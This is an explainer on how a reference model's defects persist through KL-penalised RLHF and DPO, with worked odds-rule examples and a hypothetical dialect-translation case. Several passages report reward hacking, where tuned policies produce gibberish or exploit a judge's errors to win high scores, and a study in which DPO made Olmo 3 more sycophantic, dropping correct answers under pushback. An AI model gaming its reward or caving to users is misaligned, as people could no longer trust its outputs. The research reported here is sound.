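# How a reference model's defects carry over into preference-tuned language models

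## Preference fine-tuning and the three roles of the reference model

In preference fine-tuning, developers train a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Most chat assistants go through some form of it. A penalty usually keeps the model close to a frozen earlier version, called the reference model. This penalty guards against several known failures, but it can also preserve the earlier model's habits and faults, even where people prefer something else.

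### From raw text to preference pairs

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. It can then continue a text in any manner found in its sources, good or bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half its answers on the subject.

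The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example responses, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have continued it with more questions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, points out that the SFT loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it also teaches the model to imitate the poor examples.

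Comparisons avoid both problems. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 but abandoned them because good raters used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed. A preference dataset is a list of triplets: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "loser"). In many recent datasets, another language model picks the winner, so the data reflect human preferences less directly.

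### The reward model, the penalty and the DPO loss

To learn from such pairs one needs an account of how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a number, its reward $r$, and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

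Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for the rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. First, developers train a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable weights $\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training minimises

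$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss is small when the reward model scores winners well above losers. Second, they tune the language model to score well. The model under training is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The objective is

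$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence weighted by beta (β). The divergence is the average, over those same responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write some response, the log of that ratio is about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier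 work on tuning smaller networks and applied it to GPT-2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this formula, with the SFT model as the usual reference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective has a closed form, the reference model's distribution reweighted toward high reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula round and solved it for the reward, which comes out as

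$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The leftover term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry looks only at differences, so it cancels. Call the first term on the right the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

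This is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The implicit reward measures how far the policy has moved a response's probability from its value under the reference model. At β = 0.1, a response whose probability rises from 1% to 2% has an implicit reward of 0.07, while a response whose probability is 40% under both models has an implicit reward of zero.

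Regrouping the terms makes the reference model's part plainer. As *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) sets out, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is β times the sum of two log-ratios, written here without the prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}$$

Training can change only the first. The second, the reference log-ratio, measures how much more probable the rejected response is than the preferred one under the reference model, and it is fixed for each pair. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that one can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts, and then remove the model from memory. The stored probabilities still affect how strongly each pair influences the policy, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. *Pre-DPO*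 (2025) accordingly describes the reference model as a "data weight adjuster".

### Why keep a reference model at all

Early experiments showed why the penalty is needed. Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, the model produced meaningless strings that the classifier scored highly, such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced similarly incoherent text.

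With a reward model trained on human choices, the failure is more gradual. Stiennon and colleagues tuned a series of policies at different values of β and had people judge the summaries. Light tuning improved the summaries, but further tuning made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One heavily tuned policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and the same misspellings and pleas appeared in its summaries of unrelated posts. Stiennon and colleagues called this over-optimisation, meaning that past a certain point, a better score on the learned reward comes with a worse result on the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later replaced the human raters with a second reward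 model, whose scores served as the true reward, and fitted curves that predict those scores from how far the policy has moved. DPO can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same kind of curve, plotted against distance from the reference model, fitted the win rates of DPO-type methods.

The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. A policy that only maximises Bradley-Terry reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes 100–0; *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews this collapse. The penalty also guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it gained in earlier training (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In the novel-writing task, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only style,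 and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the reference model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a fixed limit on divergence from a reference policy the consensus recipe, but their analysis shows the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Their proof assumes a reference model whose choices are unrelated to quality, which is hardly true of a real SFT model, but the predicted gains fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%). If the rate holds generally, collecting more preferences only slowly increases how far a policy can safely move from the reference model.

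The penalty does not always prevent reward hacking, in which a model wins high scores by exploiting the judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against an automatic judge, at four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and with no penalty at all. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs for long-form reasoning that omit the penalty, and argues that a flawed reward remains flawed however strong the penalty. Standard DPO, however, still seems to need the anchor. In *GAW-PO* (2026), standard DPO's benchmark scores peaked near β = 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values.

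### One model, three roles

The penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference model. In practice, the same model usually also serves as the policy's starting point and generates the responses that people compare. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard arrangement, in which the SFT model serves as the reference and the policy starts as a copy of it. In Rafailov and colleagues' pipeline, the SFT model also generates the responses for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues used their SFT model for all three purposes and started their reward model from it too.

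A defect can pass through any of these roles, by a different mechanism each time.

**The anchor.** The penalty discourages an answer more strongly the less often the reference model gives it. If people prefer an answer that the reference model almost never writes, the policy needs a larger gain in reward to adopt it than to adopt a common one. Lowering β weakens this effect.

The reference model provides the policy's **starting weights**. The data and the number of training steps limit how far the policy moves from them. Behaviour that no comparison covers may well stay the same. Setting β to zero doesn't change this, because training still starts from the reference model and makes only limited changes to it.

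**The source of the responses.** A comparison gives information only about how two responses differ, so it gives none about a fault they share. Raters also cannot choose a response that the source model never wrote.

The third role, writing the responses, goes to a model other than the reference model more often than the textbook pipeline suggests. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown model, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning a small model on the preferred responses. Developers of open models now choose deliberately which models write the responses. In *Tulu 3* (2024), DPO worked better when some of the responses came from the SFT model than when all came from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses was what mattered. When all the responses came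 from strong models, the two were too alike for the policy to gain anything.

That search for contrast unintentionally made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. Half of its main DPO data paired a preferred response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. The larger Qwen model caves in far more often than the smaller one, and the policy learned this difference. When the researchers trained on the Qwen pairs alone, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, it fell to 0.6%. Both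 runs started from the same weights, so the labelled pairs must account for the gap. The rate also rose under SimPO and ORPO, whose losses contain no reference model, so removing the reference model does not prevent this transfer.

### Two senses of overfitting

People who complain that a tuned model has "overfitted" may mean that the policy has kept the reference model's habits where the preferences favor something else. They may also mean that it has fitted accidents of the preference data, either quirks of the particular raters or errors the reward model made because it was trained on limited examples. A bias toward length is a familiar example. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on such edits scored the edited version higher only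 63% of the time. Tuning a policy on that reward model can therefore reward longer summaries where people prefer shorter ones.

Increasing β is the usual way to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but it also keeps the policy close to the reference model's old habits. Decreasing β lets the policy move away from those habits, but also into regions where the reward model is less reliable.

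In a finished model, defects inherited from the reference model can be hard to tell apart from those caused by the preference data. Ziegler and colleagues gathered 60,000 judgements of summaries and trained what they called "smart copiers". Tuned directly from the pretrained model, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The preference data seems to have encouraged this. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are nearly always accurate. Some raters may also have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. But the starting model also mattered a great deal. When the researchers ran the same procedure from a supervised model, the figures were only 6% and 30%, even though raters preferred the policy that copied more in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74%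 on news. Changing the starting model also changed the responses that raters saw, and presumably the anchor, so the experiment does not isolate which role made the difference.

A tuned model may behave in some way because people wanted it to or because the reference model already did. For example, if a translation model answers everyone in one dialect, its raters may have liked that dialect, they may never have seen another, or they may have preferred another too weakly to overcome the penalty for departing from the reference model.

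## How the KL penalty moves the best possible policy

A preference must reach a certain strength before it outweighs the KL penalty. A short formula gives that strength for a policy that maximises the penalised objective exactly. The reference model's probabilities are a factor in the formula, so they affect the policy even when training is perfect and the reward model captures human preferences exactly.

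### The closed-form optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Suppose that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing by β doesn't change which policy is best. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums then merge into one:

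$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

The numerator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ for the numerator gives

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

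$Z$ does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for $\pi^*$ to obtain DPO.

The best possible policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as possible answers. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%. Suppose also that coffee's reward is 0 and tea's is 0.405, which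 under Bradley-Terry means that 60% of raters prefer tea. At β = 1, coffee's weight stays at 0.9 and tea's rises from 0.1 to 0.15. After rescaling, the best possible policy suggests tea 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it.

### The odds rule

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels $Z$, which is convenient because $Z$ sums over every possible response and is expensive to estimate. What remains is the ratio of the reference probabilities times $e^{(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta}$. If a share α of raters prefers $y_w$, then under Bradley-Terry $e^{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}$ is simply the raters' odds, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. So

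$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The tuned odds equal the reference odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this rule for both RLHF and DPO, assuming that the data contain the true proportions of raters who prefer each response and that those proportions follow the Bradley-Terry model.

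The table applies the rule to the drinks, with 60% of raters preferring tea in every case. Each entry is tea's share under the best possible policy.

| Tea's share under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.2% | 5% | 77% |

Tea overtakes coffee only when β is smaller than the logarithm of the raters' odds for tea divided by the logarithm of the reference model's odds against tea. That threshold is about 0.18 when the reference model suggests tea 10% of the time, 0.09 at 1% and 0.06 at 0.1%. For the policy to suggest tea 60% of the time, as the raters' split implies, β would have to be 0.16 in the 10% case and 0.08 in the 1% case. Developers normally set one β for all prompts, so a value that suits one prompt will leave the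 policy too close to the reference model on some prompts and exaggerate the majority's view on others.

A model can suggest tea in many different wordings. If they all earn the same reward, the rule also holds for their combined probability. It therefore applies to kinds of answer, such as the dialects a translation model chooses between, as well as to single strings.

### Rare answers and equally good answers

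A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimum, however high its reward. DPO's implicit reward is undefined for such a response, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that this reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small. Language models normally give every token some probability, so exact zeros are unusual. In practice, the problem arises with answers that the reference model gives once in ten thousand or a million samples.

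The same formula implies that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that grade individual steps of reasoning, concludes that the policy therefore cannot collapse. This is true only in the sense that no action's probability reaches zero. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two answers, 80% of raters prefer the first, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then favors the first answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million, to one, so users are unlikely to see the answer that 20% of raters prefer.

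GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the policy that maximises the objective is narrow, so a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce a narrow policy. Part of their argument is that when β is small, slight differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they use as an example of weak regularisation, a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scoring one by about 22,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to raters splitting 50.25 to 49.75.

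When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every value of β. Equal rewards are common when an automatic check marks answers only as right or wrong. If the reference model reaches a correct result by one method 95% of the time and by another 5%, the optimum keeps the ratio at 19 to 1. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change this ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by raising the rewards of good but rare answers enough to offset their lower reference probability, and they report more varied output with no loss of quality.

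*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward a single answer, and that developers have to tune β carefully to prevent collapse. With a large enough β, the policy keeps the reference model's mix of answers, but if that mix was narrow and the rewards are equal, the penalty does not widen it.

### Preference matching

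If 60% of people prefer tea, how often should a model suggest it? Xiao and colleagues answer that for questions of taste or opinion it should do so 60% of the time. They say a policy has the property of preference matching when

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry probability. They don't ask for it when a question has one correct answer. Their motivating case is a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and it can't learn the split from a model that always names the more popular dish.

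Standard RLHF doesn't have this property. Write $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's split between two responses and $p_{\mathrm{reward}}$ for the split implied by the rewards after dividing them by β. The optimum's split is

$$p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y_1)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1)+p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_2)}$$

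This is the odds rule in terms of shares. In general, it matches preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split, and no real SFT model is evenly split on every prompt. The bias remains even when the reward model is perfect, so it is different from the reward-model errors blamed for skewed output in many earlier papers. Stopping training early may reduce the bias but doesn't remove it, because the target is biased.

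Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help either. All f-divergences compare two models through the ratio of their probabilities, $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Maximising reward under any such penalty makes that ratio a function of the reward, so the policy is still the reference probability multiplied by that function. Only the KL divergence makes the function an exponential, so with the others the policy fails to match Bradley-Terry preferences even when β is 1 and the reference model is uniform.

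In the extreme outcome, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the policy practically ignores a minority's preference. A reference model that puts almost all its probability on one response can cause this, and so can a small β. At β = 0.1, a response that more than 70% of raters prefer gets over 99% of the probability. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's split was much more even.

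Some of that lopsidedness probably comes from comparing whole strings. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length, and two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities even when they express the same view. Xiao and colleagues also suspect length, though they say the exact cause is unclear. Their measurement shows that the reference model assigns very uneven probabilities to particular wordings, but it is weaker evidence that minority opinions disappear.

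To find a penalty that does match preferences, they added an unknown function $R(\pi(y))$ to the reward and asked what form it must take. At the best policy, a small shift of probability from one response to another must bring no gain, which requires $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ to be the same for every response. Under preference matching, $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting and integrating gives

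$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with constants don't affect which policy is best. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives an identity that makes the connection with the usual penalty clear:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\text{entropy of }\pi+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

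The KL penalty combines a bonus for spreading probability across responses with a term that favors responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Preference matching removes the second term and gives the bonus a weight of exactly 1.

Without the KL penalty, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are, and a figure that high means the text is close to gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. The penalty had prevented them by keeping the output close to the reference model's, and a reward model that has learned only from sensible text may well not score them low enough to do the same.

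Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed conditional preference matching. The policy receives the plain entropy bonus where the reference probability is at least a threshold α (unrelated to the raters' share above), and the ordinary KL penalty where it is lower. The optimal policy then matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. Xiao and colleagues tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. They presumably applied the threshold token by token, since almost no complete response is that probable.

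The experiments used a public set of about 125,000 comparisons for training and testing. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and measured the divergence between the tuned model's split and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, standard RLHF scored 2.23 and conditional preference matching at α = 0.3 scored 1.57, an improvement of about 29%. For OPT-1.3B, the best result was 0.68, against 1.16 for standard RLHF. Scores are comparable only at the same β, because the experiments divide the reward by β, which changes the target.

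The Llama result fits the theory but isn't a strong test of it. At β = 1 the standard model's divergence from the reference model was only 0.01, so the 2.23 must largely measure how much the SFT model already disagreed with the reward model. The new method diverged further, to 0.07. The average length of its responses rose from 108 to 254 and their perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64, while their entropy fell even though the method is built around an entropy bonus. The metric also compares the policy only with the reward model, whose splits may differ from people's.

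Conditional matching also leaves part of the original problem in place, because the reference model still determines which responses count as normal. A good answer that it rarely gives can fall below the threshold, where the optimum still includes the reference probability as a factor.

### Should the optimum depend on the reference model?

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, argue that an optimal policy should reflect what people prefer, regardless of which reference model the developer chose. They argue that it also should not change with the function that converts preference probabilities into scores, because preferences are fundamentally rankings.

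Their proof that existing methods fail this standard compares two candidate responses, A and B, with two opponents, C and D. A beats C 90% of the time and D 20% of the time, while B beats each of them 56% of the time. If the reference model writes C and D equally often, B wins more often on average, 56% to 55%. If it writes C nine times out of ten, A wins more often, 83% to 56%.

This example doesn't establish the point about the penalty, because its objective contains no KL term and the reference model only supplies the opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the choice of opponents and the reference policy as separate inputs to the optimum, and Li and colleagues vary only the opponents. When Bradley-Terry holds and the score is the log-odds of winning, each candidate's score is its own reward minus the opponents' average reward, so the opponents don't affect which candidate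 ranks first. Li and colleagues prove an equivalent result. The odds rule supports their complaint better than their example does, because under that rule the reference model still matters when Bradley-Terry holds.

Li and colleagues' ideal policy is given an opposing response and produces the reply most likely to beat it. That reply doesn't depend on how often the reference model writes the opposing response, so the ideal policy is invariant. But it always produces a single winning reply, which leaves out the preference of even a 49% minority. An invariant policy therefore doesn't necessarily match people's preferences. The loss that Li and colleagues train on also includes the KL penalty, so its optimum again contains the reference probability as a factor. InSPO improved benchmark results, for example raising DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult queries, from 16.3% to 23.9%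 with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Such scores don't show whether the policy would be the same with another reference model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the best defence of the optimum's dependence on the reference model in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They read the optimum as an instance of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tuned policy is the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by the evidence. On this reading, the optimum should depend on the reference model, just as a diagnosis should depend on the doctor's estimate of how common the disease is. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also proves this equivalence for agents that take a series of actions.

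Korbak and colleagues' main argument is that, without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto one answer even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible sequence. They argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where people may want only the single best output, because it shows how uncertain the model is. They also say that the most probable translation is often poor, and that methods that draw on the whole distribution can find a better one.

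The mathematics is exact, but the analogy to Bayesian inference is imperfect. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior loses influence as evidence accumulates. Here the developer fixes the weight of the evidence by choosing β. A 60–40 split among a million raters moves the optimum no further than the same split among a hundred; the larger sample only measures the split more precisely. More data reduces the prior's influence only if the developer also weakens the penalty, as the analysis by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias in effect recommends.

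An SFT model's probabilities, which serve as the prior, reflect how often its training text contained a given kind of answer. That frequency is at best a rough guide to quality. It separates language from gibberish very well, as the failure of unconditional preference matching showed, but it may not indicate at all which of two fluent answers people would prefer. The Bayesian reading doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Korbak and colleagues note that crowdworkers may favour particular varieties of a language.

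The Bayesian argument gives a good reason to have some prior, which full invariance would discard, but it doesn't justify any particular one. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. A defect inherited through the KL penalty is part of a wrong target, so better optimisation will reproduce it more faithfully.

### When raters agree

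At the other extreme, unanimous preferences can override the reference model. If every rater prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite gap in reward, which outweighs any penalty. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that the penalty weakens steadily as preferences approach unanimity.

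Small samples make this much more common. If 80% of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it about half the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single label with real unanimity, because one person's choice is a very poor estimate of how a population splits. DPO's loss does not distinguish between the two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO with three possible actions and a dataset that compared each pair once, and it put all its probability on the top action at every penalty weight they tried.

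They expect RLHF with a separate reward model to be less vulnerable, because in practice the reward model doesn't fit its data perfectly. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still partly constrains the policy. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. With two responses and unanimous raters, the average win probabilities differ by 0.5, so the preference multiplies the reference odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. If the reference model is evenly split, IPO's optimum gives the winner 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, whereas DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases.

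The same limit also preserves a reference model's faults. Suppose the reference model gives the better response 1% of the time and everyone prefers that response. At β = 1, the optimal policy under IPO gives the better response 1.6% of the time, and even at β = 0.1 it does so only 60% of the time. Developers who adopt IPO to avoid overfitting their labels therefore accept a stronger influence from the reference model where people agree most.

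*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, and doesn't keep either probability near its reference value. Both responses can lose probability to a third that isn't in the data. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives an example with three responses and comparisons between only two of them, where infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

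All these results describe policies at the exact optimum. Real training usually stops well short of it, and Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

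## A translation model that defaults to one dialect

Two translations of a sentence can be equally accurate and fluent but differ in dialect. Readers may well prefer one of them, so dialect is a good test of the odds rule. The model in the calculation below is hypothetical, but real systems show similar defaults. Researchers can seldom say how much of a default comes from the reference model.

### One dialect choice, then five

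Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to translate English into a language with two written dialects, A and B. Most of the example translations are in dialect A, and the resulting SFT model, which serves as the reference model, uses A 95% of the time and B 5%. The developer then shows readers pairs of translations that differ only in dialect, and the readers prefer B in 70% of comparisons. Suppose the reward model reproduces this 70% preference exactly and training finds the best possible policy.

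The odds rule then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{5}{95}\times\left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the odds are 0.12, which gives B a share of about 11%. Its share rises to 22% at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.1, although the readers' preferences are the same in all three cases. B overtakes A only if β is below log(70/30)/log(95/5), or about 0.29, and its share matches the readers' 70% when β is about 0.22. If a developer chose 0.5, the model would still use A for 78% of its translations, and users might reasonably conclude that the readers had preferred A. At 0.1 the model would almost never use A, even though A won 30% of the comparisons.

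Most sentences contain more than one word or construction that differs between dialects. "You're waiting for the bus" is *Estás à espera do autocarro* in European Portuguese and *Você está esperando o ônibus* in Brazilian Portuguese. The two versions differ in form of address, verb construction and noun. Suppose a sentence in the hypothetical language has five such choices, and the reference model makes each one independently with the same 95–5 split. An all-A translation is then $19^5$, or about 2.5 million, times as probable as an all-B translation. Readers judge the translation as a whole and still prefer B in 70% of comparisons. If we consider only these two versions, B's share at β = 0.1 is now about 0.2%, and B overtakes A only if β is below about 0.058.

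| β | B's share, one dialect choice | B's share, five dialect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.0002% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Each extra choice multiplies the reference model's odds against B by 19, while the readers' preference counts only once. For the threshold to stay at 0.29, readers would have to prefer the all-B translation in 98.6% of comparisons.

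No single β gives B its 70% share in both sentences. A β of 0.054 does so in the sentence with five choices, but it leaves A with a chance of about one in 300,000 in the sentence with one choice. A β of 0.22 works for the sentence with one choice, but it leaves B with a chance of about one in 56,000 in the sentence with five. A translator tuned at a single β could therefore use B for short sentences and A for long ones, even though readers' preferences are the same for both.

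Assuming independent choices exaggerates the effect, because a model that has just written a B word is usually more likely to write another. If the first choice determined all the others, the reference odds would be 19 to 1 again, so for most real sentences the threshold should lie between 0.058 and 0.29.

The comparison also leaves out the 30 possible translations that mix the two dialects. If the reward for B divides evenly among the five choices, then at β = 0.1 the policy would pick B for each choice 22% of the time, and about 72% of its translations would be mixtures. Readers may well like a mixture less than either dialect. If so, mixtures would get a lower reward, and most of their probability would go back to all-A.

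### Translation into Arabic dialects

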